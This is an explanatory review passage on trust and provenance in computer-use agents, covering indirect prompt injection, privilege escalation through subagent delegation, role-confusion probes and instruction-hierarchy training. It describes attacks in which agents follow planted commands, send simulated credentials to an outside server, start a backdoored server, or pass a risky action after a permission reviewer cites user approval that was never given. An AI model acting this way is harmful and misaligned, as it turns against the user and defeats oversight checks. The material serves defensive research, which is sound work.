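# Mixed-trust observations in computer-use agents: user instructions, interface content, retrieved text and tool output

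## What a computer-use agent observes and who wrote it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, as a person would. It receives a screenshot or a text description of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and sometimes calls to other tools. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer models for this work, and developers use them to fill in forms, test websites and carry out tasks across several applications.

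A computer-use agent reads much that its user did not write. The user's request, the labels on an application's buttons, a stranger's product review and the output of a command all end up in the model's context, the text and images from which it computes its next output. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls software environments "mixed-trust by default" for this reason. On a single screen of an email program, for example, the software's maker wrote the toolbar, the user wrote the unfinished reply, and anyone who knows the user's address could have written the open message.

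### From instruction to click

A program around the model, the harness, runs the whole cycle. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who give its Claude models a desktop, sets out a loop that goes roughly like this:

1. The user writes an instruction. Anthropic's sample asks for a picture of a cat, saved to the desktop.
2. The harness captures the screen, usually because the model has requested a screenshot.
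3. The harness builds the context: the instruction, the list of actions the model may request, the record of earlier steps and the new image.
4. The model chooses an action, such as opening the browser.
5. The model turns that intention into a place on the screen, a step known as grounding. On Anthropic's desktop tool the place is a pair of pixel coordinates, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot.
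6. The harness performs the click or keystroke on the real machine.
7. The harness returns the result, and the next round begins. The loop stops when the model answers without requesting an action, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

The model does not operate the computer directly. According to OpenAI's guide to computer use, the status "completed" on a requested action means that the model has finished writing the request. The developer's application still has to carry out the action.

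Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, a security design for these agents, put one round into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the application at step $t$, $U$ the user's instruction and $H_t$ what the agent has kept from earlier steps. Then

$$o_t = \mathrm{obs}(s_t), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{Generate}(U, H_t, o_t), \qquad \ell_t = \mathrm{Ground}(a_t, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action in words ("type this into the Description field") and $\ell_t$ the mouse and keyboard commands that realise it. The split between the last two functions is conceptual, since one model may do both in a single pass. It is worth keeping anyway, because $o_t$ appears in both. Text or images that an outsider placed on the screen can affect what the agent decides to do, and they can separately affect where the click lands. Some of $o_t$ then passes into $H_{t+1}$,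 so it is still around at the next step.

In Anthropic's interface, the harness sends each screenshot back in a message with the user role, inside a block marked as a tool result. The user's own request also arrives in a message with that role, so only the block's label distinguishes the two, and models do not always follow that distinction.

An observation may also be out of date, even if no one has tampered with it. Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. The typed text goes wherever the click has put the keyboard focus, and the agent doesn't look at the screen between the two actions. Chen and colleagues point out that windows change independently of the agent and that a permission prompt can appear after the agent has formed its plan.

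### What each form of observation contains

A screenshot shows whatever is on the display, including layout, pictures and charts. It leaves out anything below the visible part of a page or behind another window, as well as the addresses of links. It can also lose on-screen text, because the harness has to shrink large images to fit the model's limits. Anthropic therefore offers a zoom action that returns one region at full resolution, which helps with details such as file names in a sidebar. Most importantly, a screenshot doesn't record who supplied its content, and a button drawn inside an advertisement consists of pixels just as a toolbar button does.

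An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the interface, originally made for screen readers and similar software. Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree* documentation lists the tree's contents as roles, names and values, which Cloudflare's service captures after the page's scripts have run. In the sample output in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a line reads `textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]`. The tag at the end changes how grounding works, because the model can request a click on `ref_3` and the harness looks up the element, so the model doesn't have to supply coordinates that could be wrong. Some agent interfaces rely entirely on accessibility trees. Playwright's *Snapshots* page, for example, describes a browser-automation interface that returns them instead of screenshots.

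The tree is also incomplete. According to Anthropic, it often has no useful entry for interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video, remote desktops or frames from another site, so Claude uses screenshots and coordinates there instead. By default, the browser tool returns only visible elements, though a developer or the model can also request those outside the viewport. References to elements expire when the page changes materially. The page's own code can also alter the tree. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) notes that one attribute removes elements from the tree and another moves them under a different parent. An agent that treated an element's position in the tree as proof of who controls it could therefore be wrong.

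The Document Object Model, or DOM, is the tree of elements from which a browser renders a page. It holds more than either of the others, including comments, metadata and elements that never appear on the screen. It is a poor guide to what a visitor would see, since an element in the DOM can be covered by something else. It also doesn't include anything outside the browser, such as a native spreadsheet program or a system dialogue.

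Tool results are a looser category that includes shell command output, file text, lists of open tabs and acknowledgements such as "OK". After a click, "OK" means only that the harness performed the click, which may not have done anything useful. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking.

A single tool result can also contain text from several authors. When a browser action changes the open tabs, Anthropic's software appends a short footer listing each tab's title and address, but whoever runs each website writes its title. The page also controls the content of console messages and network logs. Anthropic leaves the tools that read them off by default, partly because they expose the model to more page-controlled text. Anthropic's products deliver even screenshots and accessibility trees as tool results, so the label "tool result" doesn't identify who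 wrote the content.

### Four sources, and two kinds of trust

Seip and colleagues offer a strict test for sorting web page content by author. A region is user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to display different content, and operator-controlled otherwise. Here "user" means any user of the site, not the person running the agent. Under this test, a post's timestamp is user-generated because the poster chose when to post, while the word "created" in front of it is operator-controlled. The test counts timestamps as user-generated even though they can hardly carry an attack. Seip and colleagues argue that people and models can apply it consistently, whereas judging how much harm each field could carry is a matter of opinion.

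Add the person who gives the task and the tools, and there are four sources.

| Source | Who can write to it | Authority | Reliability | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The person who runs the agent | Sets the task and its limits | Good on what they want, uneven on facts | Vague request, mistaken detail |
| First-party interface | The operator of the site or maker of the application | Cannot set tasks; its controls and rules fix what is possible | Usually high on what a control does | Stale view, confusing layout, dishonest or compromised operator |
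| Third-party text | Anyone who can post, send a message or buy an advertisement | None, unless the user lends it some | Varies from one statement to the next | Planted instructions, false facts, imitation of real controls |
| Tool output | The tool's maker, and everyone whose content the tool passes on | None | High on simple machine facts; for passed-on content, no better than its author | Error, outdated result, compromised tool, hostile text inside an honest result |

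In the second row, Choudhary and colleagues assume that the application's developer is trustworthy and classify first-party content accordingly. That assumption is reasonable for a shop owner using his own shop's software, but much less so for an agent that reaches an unfamiliar site, where the operator may be the attacker.

The table lists authority and reliability in separate columns because a source often has one without the other. Authority is a source's right to tell the agent what to do. Reliability is how far the agent can believe the source about facts. Suppose a user asks what a certain kettle costs. A search result from the shop that sells it may be the best evidence of the price, better than the user's memory and far better than the model's. But the result has no authority to make the agent buy the kettle, even if it contains an instruction for AI assistants to place an order (though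 such an instruction might be a reason to doubt the price). OpenAI states directly that no text in a page, a document or a tool result can grant the agent permission or overrule the user.

An instruction from someone with the authority to give it can also contain a mistake. For example, a user has full authority to decide where a parcel is sent but may have misremembered the address.

A user who asks the agent to follow the setup steps in a downloaded manual gives a stranger's text some authority, but only for that job. An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's own message would fail at such tasks.

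I think reliability is the harder of the two to secure in current designs, because a rule against obeying strangers does not improve it. Seip and colleagues describe an agent that needs a Python package for printing coloured text and reads the package's name in a forum post. Nobody in the forum has given the agent a command, but if an attacker has substituted the name of a different package, the agent can follow its user's instruction faithfully and still install the wrong software. Choudhary and colleagues concede a related limit in their own system, which restricts how an answer drawn from untrusted content may influence an action but does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

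### Indirect prompt injection

The best-known abuse of authority in this setting is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while doing the user's task. Greshake and colleagues (2023) first described it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, people usually assumed that the person prompting a language model was its user. They observed that applications which retrieve outside text blur the line between data and instructions, so an attacker with no access to an application could steer it by planting prompts where it was likely to retrieve them. They demonstrated this on applications they had built for the purpose and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and called for security testing of such applications and of future autonomous agents.

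Those agents now exist, and they have the same weakness. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands from web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's. A manipulated chatbot mostly produces bad text, but a manipulated computer-use agent can click with the permissions of whatever account it is logged into. Choudhary and colleagues compare this with cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which a hostile script runs in a visitor's browser because a site includes it in its own page. The effects are similar, but the agent is in a somewhat worse position because a browser has a formal grammar for telling a script from a paragraph, while a language model reads both instructions and data as ordinary prose.

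*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 instances of planted instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly one page in every 100,000 addresses. A few recurring templates account for most of the instances. About 70% were in parts of the HTML that a browser does not render, such as comments and metadata. An agent working from screenshots alone would never receive those, but one that reads the page source might. The count does not measure how often the instructions work, and the people who plant them include site owners who object to automated visitors.

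### A review, an advertisement and two fields

Choudhary and colleagues work through an example from WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on realistic websites. The example doesn't require an unusual kind of attacker. Bob, who manages an online shop, tells the agent to copy a customer review word for word into a product's Description field. The page the agent then observes contains the review, an advertisement, and an editing form with Title and Description fields.

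Four parties contributed to that step. Bob wrote the instruction, the developer of the shop software wrote the field labels and controls, a customer wrote the review, and an advertiser supplied the advertisement. Only Bob has authority over the task. The agent still needs the review, which is completely reliable evidence of what the review says, though perhaps not of the product's quality. The advertisement is visible to the agent but contributes nothing to the task.

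If the model works as intended, it selects the action `Type("Description Field", v)`, where `v` is the text of the review. Grounding turns this into a click inside the Description box followed by typing `v`.

Suppose the customer's review includes a sentence saying to put the text in the Title field. The model may treat that sentence as an instruction and choose `Type("Title Field", v)`. The agent then clicks the Title field accurately and enters the review as the product's title. Deleting the sentence would also be wrong, because Bob asked for the whole review. A correct run treats the sentence as text and types it into the Description field with the rest of the review.

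The advertisement can also cause the same damage without the advertiser issuing a command. The model chooses Description, as Bob asked, but something misleading in the advertisement disrupts the search for the field, and the coordinates fall inside the Title box. Someone who checked only the agent's stated action would approve it, because the stated action is correct.

A review can end up in the wrong field without anyone attacking the agent. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice lists ordinary reasons for a missed click: the harness did not rescale the coordinates, the target became too small in the screenshot, or similar elements were close together. The last is plausible here because the form has two text boxes. The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the review from the model while it chooses a field would prevent the customer's sentence from affecting that choice, but it would not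 help with the advertisement if that stayed visible while the model worked out where to click.

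## How an agent tells who is speaking

Bob's request, the shop's field labels and the customer's review reach the model as one long sequence. The model can tell who wrote each part only if the harness includes that information or the model can work it out from the wording.

### Role tags

A harness sends the model structured messages, each with a type. Software joins these messages into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and surrounds each message with special tokens, called role tags, that show its type. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning, its visible answer and tool output. Text under a user tag is a request that needs a response. Text under a tool tag is outside material that the model may draw on but should never obey.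 Developers train their models to rank user text above tool text in this way.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies represent tool output in different ways. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a message type for it, OpenAI's Responses interface and Google's Gemini interface use a separate kind of item, and Anthropic uses marked blocks inside user messages. The paper assigns all of these the same level of privilege, below the user's own words.

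In each case the tag records how text reached the model. When a browser tool returns the accessibility tree of Bob's page, the "Description" label therefore has the same tag as the customer's review. A developer could add extra labels to the text of the tree, but a customer could type the same labels into a review.

Screenshots are coarser still. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. A visual encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each. A connector converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses, and the model then processes

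$$H^0 = (v_1, \dots, v_{N_V}, t_1, \dots, t_{N_T})$$

where the $v$ terms come from the picture and the $t$ terms from typed text. The word "Save" on a toolbar therefore never becomes the text token "Save". It covers part of one patch or several, and the same patch may contain the edge of an advertisement. The harness can put role tags before and after the whole image, but it has no way to put them around one comment in the middle.

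### Lost provenance

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe attacks on OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, and several unnamed agents. They conclude that current designs lack input provenance tracking, a record of where each piece of the agent's input came from. One consequence, which they call "provenance-blind execution", is that retrieved text arrives with no source label or trust level, so a stranger's words can shape a decision with serious effects.

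In their main example, an attacker disguised instructions as a helpful tip in a technical forum. Operator followed the tip's link to a browser-based text editor, installed it and copied a file path out of a screenshot. After several more similar steps, the attacker could run code inside the agent's container. A source label on the forum post alone would not have prevented this, because Operator itself typed the path into another program. The label would have had to stay attached to the path from the screenshot, through the model's processing, to the agent's keystrokes.

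Jones and colleagues report case studies but no success rates, and OpenAI had added mitigations by the time the paper was published. They reproduced the same classes of failure on agents with different models and tools, which supports their view that a common design causes them. It is unknown how often an ordinary user would have encountered such a failure.

### When the harness applies the wrong tag

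A harness can also label text incorrectly, and then even a model that respected its role tags perfectly would go wrong. He and colleagues study this error, which they call instruction privilege escalation, in six harnesses for coding agents. Let $P(c)$ be the level at which a piece of content $c$ first entered the agent, and $P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(\tau)}(c)$ the level that the harness gives it when building the context at step $\tau$. The levels are

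$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system-effective}$$

where the top level includes system prompts, developer messages and the standing instructions of specialised subagents. Content gains privilege whenever $P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(\tau)}(c) > P(c)$.

Delegation is the simplest way for text the user never wrote to reach a model as a user message. A main agent reads a file and passes a task from it to a subagent, a second run of a model with a fresh context, and the harness delivers that task in the user role. Persistent goals and scheduled tasks have the same effect when a harness saves text and later inserts it as a user message. Text can gain even more authority if the main agent copies it into the instructions for a new kind of subagent, because the harness will load those instructions as a system prompt.

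He and colleagues compared the two treatments on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. An attacker's repository contained a request to start a server with an undisguised backdoor. When the agent read the request as file content, it inspected the server, recognised the danger and declined. When the repository's instructions first led the main agent to delegate the job to a subagent, the subagent started the server. Codex's permission reviewer, a separate model check on proposed actions, rated this action as high risk but allowed it on the false grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

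With no restriction on actions, the attacks achieved all 13 of the researchers' objectives on all six harnesses. They also achieved all 13 under automatic permission review on the three harnesses that offer it. Across the configurations, attacks that moved text from the tool level to the user level succeeded 97.3% of the time on average, counting only cases where the escalation had already happened. Attacks that reached the system level succeeded 80.3% of the time.

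The Codex comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the role tag. The agent that declined had read the server's code, whereas the subagent that wrote it would run the script directly had a fresh context. This could explain some of the difference in their behavior. The permission reviewer is clearer evidence because it cited the false user approval as its reason.

He and colleagues tested coding agents, not agents that work through a graphical interface, but a computer-use harness that splits tasks between subagents could make the same mistake with text from a screen. There is also no obviously correct tag for a delegated task. The subagent needs a task from someone, but the main agent may have taken its wording from the user, a web page or both.

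### Role probes

Even when the harness tags every text correctly, the model's internal representation of a text may not match its tag. Ye and colleagues set out to measure this mismatch. For each token, every layer of a model computes a vector called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to find out what information they contain.

Ordinary conversations make poor training data for such a probe. Text under user tags also tends to sound like a user, with questions and requests, so the probe could score well by learning the style and ignoring the tag. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from large collections of web text and wrapped each one in the tags for every role, which gave about 1,250 sequences per model. They excluded the hidden states of the tags themselves from the training data and used filler text to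 equalise positions. The probe could therefore learn only how a tag changes the representation of the words inside it.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$, the probability it gives to role $r$ is

$$P_\ell(r \mid h_{\ell,t}) = \frac{\exp(w_{\ell,r} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r})}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{\ell,r'} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r'})}$$

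where $w$ and $b$ are the weights that training sets. "Userness" is this probability when $r$ is the user role, and "Toolness" is the equivalent for tool output. A Userness of 80% means that the hidden state looks to the probe like that of a token under a user tag. It does not directly measure trust or obedience. The probabilities also have to add up to 100% over whatever roles the probe covers, so Userness is relative to the alternatives on offer.

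Ye and colleagues first tested a short conversation about growing tomatoes on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The user's words averaged 74% Userness with correct tags and 75% with all tags removed. This is surprising because the probe's training data differed only in their tags, so it should have had no clear basis for scoring untagged text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way.

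They then put tag and style in conflict. They ran 200 real conversations with the correct tags, then again with everything inside tool tags. The second condition resembles an indirect prompt injection written in a user's style. If the tags controlled the representation, Userness should have dropped close to zero in that condition.

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
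|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for a model internally treating text as coming from the source it imitates, even when its tag names a different source. User-style text kept between 76% and 88% Userness under tool tags. The tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but style had a far larger effect. Text in the style of the model's own answers was even harder to relabel and kept 85% to 98% of its "Assistantness" under tool tags. The pattern held throughout the model's layers.

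The figures in the table come from conversations that the researchers had retagged entirely. In 100 simulated attacks on an agent, with the command planted in a web page, the command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. This is still a serious confusion, but it is much less one-sided than in the table.

Position has a similar effect on the system role, at least in gpt-oss-20b. The probe scored untagged text at the very start of the context almost entirely as a system prompt. A real system prompt, correctly tagged but placed 100 tokens in, scored only about 5% on the system role. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of the system score to Userness predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for counting tokens. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative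 one, so 0.5 is guessing.

### A thousand agent trials

If role confusion matters for security, a planted command with higher Userness should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b with command-line access. They asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a file of simulated credentials to an outside server. The attack counted as successful if the agent sent the file.

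Ye and colleagues placed the same command in 212 templates. Some stated who was supposedly speaking, others imitated the message formats of various models, and 30 were controls with no signal about role. The researchers measured Userness on the command alone, so the template's words did not count directly towards the score. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up only 24% of the set but filled the entire top 5% by Userness. A plain statement about who was speaking therefore moved the model's representation of a command in the same direction as a real user tag would have.

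In 1,000 trials drawn at random from the templates and ten Wikipedia articles, the attack success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

Userness predicted attack success even after Ye and colleagues accounted for the role that each template declared. They controlled for declared role in a regression because templates that mention the user might be better attacks for some other reason and just happen to have high Userness. The coefficient on Userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. For a template that presents the command as the assistant's text, the fitted chance of success rises from about 10% at zero Userness to about 70% at a Userness of 0.5.

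In a separate experiment, researchers planted fabricated text in the style of a model's own reasoning, and models often acted on it as if they had reached the conclusion themselves. The planted text succeeded much less often when the researchers rewrote it in a plainer style but kept its argument. Because they changed the style deliberately, the result shows that style affects success, not just that the two are correlated. It is weaker evidence that style works through the model's perception of roles, since rewriting a passage can change other things about it too.

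### From prediction to cause

The agent trials used only one model, one command and ten pages. The model, gpt-oss-20b, was also unusually vulnerable to injection. In an earlier test by Ye and colleagues, plain injections succeeded 26% of the time against it and at most 2% against the other models. The probes cover four open-weight text models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot run them on closed models, because a probe needs access to the hidden states.

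The trials also do not establish whether Userness causes the agent to comply. A template might raise both Userness and compliance by making a command look relevant to the task. Settling this would require changing the internal representation directly while keeping the text the same.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, come closest to doing this. They define role as whether a piece of text is an authorised instruction or data to process, so their measure differs from Userness. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, they found a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in the hidden states that separates instructions from data. They then took the hidden state $h$ from one prompt and replaced only its component along $\mathbf{d}$ with that of another prompt, $h^D$:

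$$h' = h + \mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^{\top}(h^D - h)$$

One prompt called for a weather service and the other for a calculator. In layers 18 to 22, the replacement flipped the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of 100 pairs, while replacing everything except that component flipped it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, the replacement never flipped the choice, although a probe could already read the role there. This is a reason for caution about Ye and colleagues' results, which are mostly from middle layers, because a probe may find information at a depth where changing it would not alter the next action.

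The flips are also hard to interpret because both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, so they did not differ in role. The direction must therefore also carry some information about the choice of tool. In a more relevant experiment, pushing the hidden state away from the instruction side in a later layer cut attack success from 46% to 26% on a controlled set without harming ordinary tasks, but it had no clear effect on a smaller version of the model. These results moderately support the idea that a role-like signal helps determine what an agent does, but they aren't a causal test of Userness.

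No strict replication of the role-confusion study seems to exist yet. The closest work is *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), by Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI. They adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and measured how much planted text resembled a system prompt rather than a user message. This score separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. It separated failed attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. These results fit the original finding, clearly on Qwen but only weakly on Gemma.

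Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. That wording might raise the system score by itself and inflate the link. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of 800 on Qwen, where the gap was larger, so they probably don't explain the main result. A bigger problem for role confusion as a full explanation is that Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction, did better, reaching 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks. Role confusion may be one of several failures that occur together.

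*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports conflicting evidence. Probes on four open-weight models identified the source of text with at least 97.5% accuracy, but fell to chance once Leong removed the role markers and delimiters. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the signal survived that removal. Both results can be right if Leong's texts were similar in style across sources, because the models would then have had no other cue to the source. Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states to change behaviour, did not change whether the model mentioned a tool in any of Leong's 1,895 trials. This is weak evidence against role confusion, because mentioning a tool is a crude measure and the steering may have used the wrong direction. Leong, an independent researcher, has withdrawn the main claims of the paper's first version.

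Researchers also disagree about whether models misjudge the source of a command or judge it correctly and obey anyway. Ye and colleagues argue for misjudgement. They attribute the resistance of stronger models to memorised attack patterns, but they infer this from the probes and from other researchers' success with adaptive attacks, without measuring memorisation itself. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns in which a probe had flagged a planted instruction, the model openly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Recognising a risk is not quite the same as identifying who is speaking, but better perception of roles would probably not have been enough in those cases.

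The Codex result from He and colleagues also suggests that role tags still have some influence on behaviour. This is compatible with role confusion, because a delegated task has both a user tag and the style of a user's request. An attacker who gets a harness to relabel text benefits from both the tag and the wording.

### Words that arrive as pixels

No published study appears to have applied role probes to text that a model reads from an image. Ye and colleagues gave the four models in their experiments every word as text tokens. This is a large gap for computer-use agents, many of which work mainly from screenshots.

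The closest equivalent is by Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They replayed recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and added a banner with malicious instructions to one screenshot in each task. A probe on the hidden states distinguished these steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, position and colour, and the probe did about as well, so it had apparently learned to detect the banner itself. The test set had only 20 malicious steps, so the experiment can't rule out that the meaning of the words contributed something. The probe was meant to detect attacks rather than roles, but anyone who builds a role probe for screenshots will need the same kind of control.

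Behavioural experiments suggest that the results for typed text may not carry over directly to text in images. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six vision-language models pairs of incompatible instructions, one typed and one inside an image. Each model almost always followed an image instruction when it was the only one. When the two conflicted, the models were more likely to follow the typed instruction, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 for Kimi-K2.6. The two instructions were framed identically, so the preference came from the channel. If that preference extends to agents, a command in a screenshot may have less influence than the same command in an accessibility tree.

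Relying on this would be risky. A planted command need not contradict the user outright, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) reports that plainly visible handwritten or printed fake tasks can distract vision-language models from the user's query. Sometimes the model should follow text inside an image, because that text may be the user's actual request, as in the training data of *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). A photograph of a handwritten to-do list and a screenshot of a stranger's comment both reach the model as image patches, although only the first would have the user's authority.

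To test this directly, the researchers could render the same passages as images, place them under each role tag, and train probes on the hidden states of the image patches. They could then check whether user-style wording in an image keeps its Userness under a tool tag. Until someone runs this test, the 76% to 88% figures apply to accessibility trees, page source and command output, and only by analogy to screenshots.

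## Training models to rank their sources

Role tags protect the user only if the model has learned which source to obey when instructions conflict. Developers therefore train models on a ranking of sources, called the instruction hierarchy. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

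### The rule

A model that follows the hierarchy collects the instructions in its context, gives each one the rank of its source, drops those that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, and acts on the rest. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, write this down formally. Let $\mathcal{I}(C)$ be the set of instructions in the context $C$, and $\ell_i$ the rank of instruction $i$. The instructions that remain active are

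$$\mathcal{A}(C) = \mathcal{I}(C) \setminus \{\, i : \exists\, j \in \mathcal{I}(C),\ \ell_j \succ \ell_i,\ j \text{ conflicts with } i \,\}$$

In the shop example, the customer's sentence about the Title field arrives as tool output and conflicts with Bob's request, so the model does not treat it as an instruction.

Now suppose the review also asks the agent to mark the product as sold out. Bob said nothing about stock, so the request doesn't contradict him, and whether the rule blocks it depends on what counts as a conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the hierarchy so that a lower-ranked instruction stands whenever some response can satisfy both it and every instruction ranked above it. Read literally, that definition would let the customer change Bob's stock levels. Kariyappa and Suh avoid this by treating an action as a conflict if it falls outside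 the scope that higher-ranked sources have authorised. Their definition is safer, but the model has to infer from "copy this review" that stock levels are not part of the job.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. Gros and Gleave (2026) point out in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* that the December 2025 version gives tool messages "no authority". Under this rule, a model should not obey an instruction in a tool message even when no other instruction contradicts it.

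### Published rankings

OpenAI's first Model Spec ranked platform, developer, user and tool, in that order. By default, it treated instructions inside quoted text, images, attachments and tool outputs as information rather than commands, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the order in a later revision as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

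OpenAI can issue instructions at several ranks. Its guidelines are defaults that rank below the user because users may change them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user asking the model to roast them, a request that generally overrides the default against abuse. Users and developers cannot override OpenAI's hard safety boundaries.

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so tool output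 probably still has no authority.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) describes Anthropic's usage policy and constitutional principles as similarly tiered. Gros and Gleave note that Meta expects its latest model to follow the hierarchy, but that many other developers don't appear to publish anything on the subject.

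### Teaching the rule by preference

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later researchers have often used preference training, which makes a better response to a prompt more likely relative to a worse one. For the hierarchy, each prompt contains a conflict between two levels, and the better response follows the higher level while the worse one follows the lower.

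Bolliger and Jäger built about 8,700 such training examples for five levels, numbered from 0 for the platform's rules to 4 for tool output. Their innovation is to require a larger gap between the two responses when a violation is graver. If level $j$ has overridden level $i$, the required margin is

$$\delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. A tool output that overrides the platform's rules gets a margin of $16\alpha$. A tool output that overrides the user gets $\alpha$, the smallest margin of all ten pairs. This makes sense if the main worry is a breach of platform policy, but it is an awkward choice for computer-use agents, because indirect prompt injection is usually a conflict between tool output and the user. Bolliger and Jäger recognise that the method supervises conflicts between neighbouring levels only weakly, and they introduce those last, after the model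 has learned the clearer cases. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method improved adherence to the ranking over ordinary preference training, with half as many unnecessary refusals.

### Training against a live attacker

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They designed their dataset to avoid three ways such training can go wrong. A model may fail a task because the task is hard, which teaches it nothing about ranking. A language model used as the grader may reward responses that only look right. And a model may learn to refuse whenever it sees a word like "password", which scores well in a narrow set of tests but makes the model useless.

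Each task therefore starts as a skeleton with a simple higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction might require valid JSON or forbid the model from revealing a PIN. The program checks only whether the response follows the higher-ranked instruction, so it stays valid whatever text goes into the slot.

During training, a second model without safety guardrails acts as the attacker and fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether the grader passed the response, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The researchers then sample several responses to the final message and update the model being trained according to their scores. The attacker's own weights never change, but its attacks get harder over time because it tests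 them on a model that is improving. To discourage blanket refusal, some tasks contain harmless requests that the attacker has reworded to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human attackers who adapted to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The second gain is more impressive because a model generated all the training attacks. Science and mathematics scores barely changed, but ordinary conversation got somewhat worse. The win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much users would like the responses fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

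Most of the named benchmarks test conflicts between a system or developer instruction and a user instruction. The trained model also got the maximum score on an internal test of prompt injection through tools. That test used a fixed set of attacks, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who can keep trying new ones.

### How well current models comply

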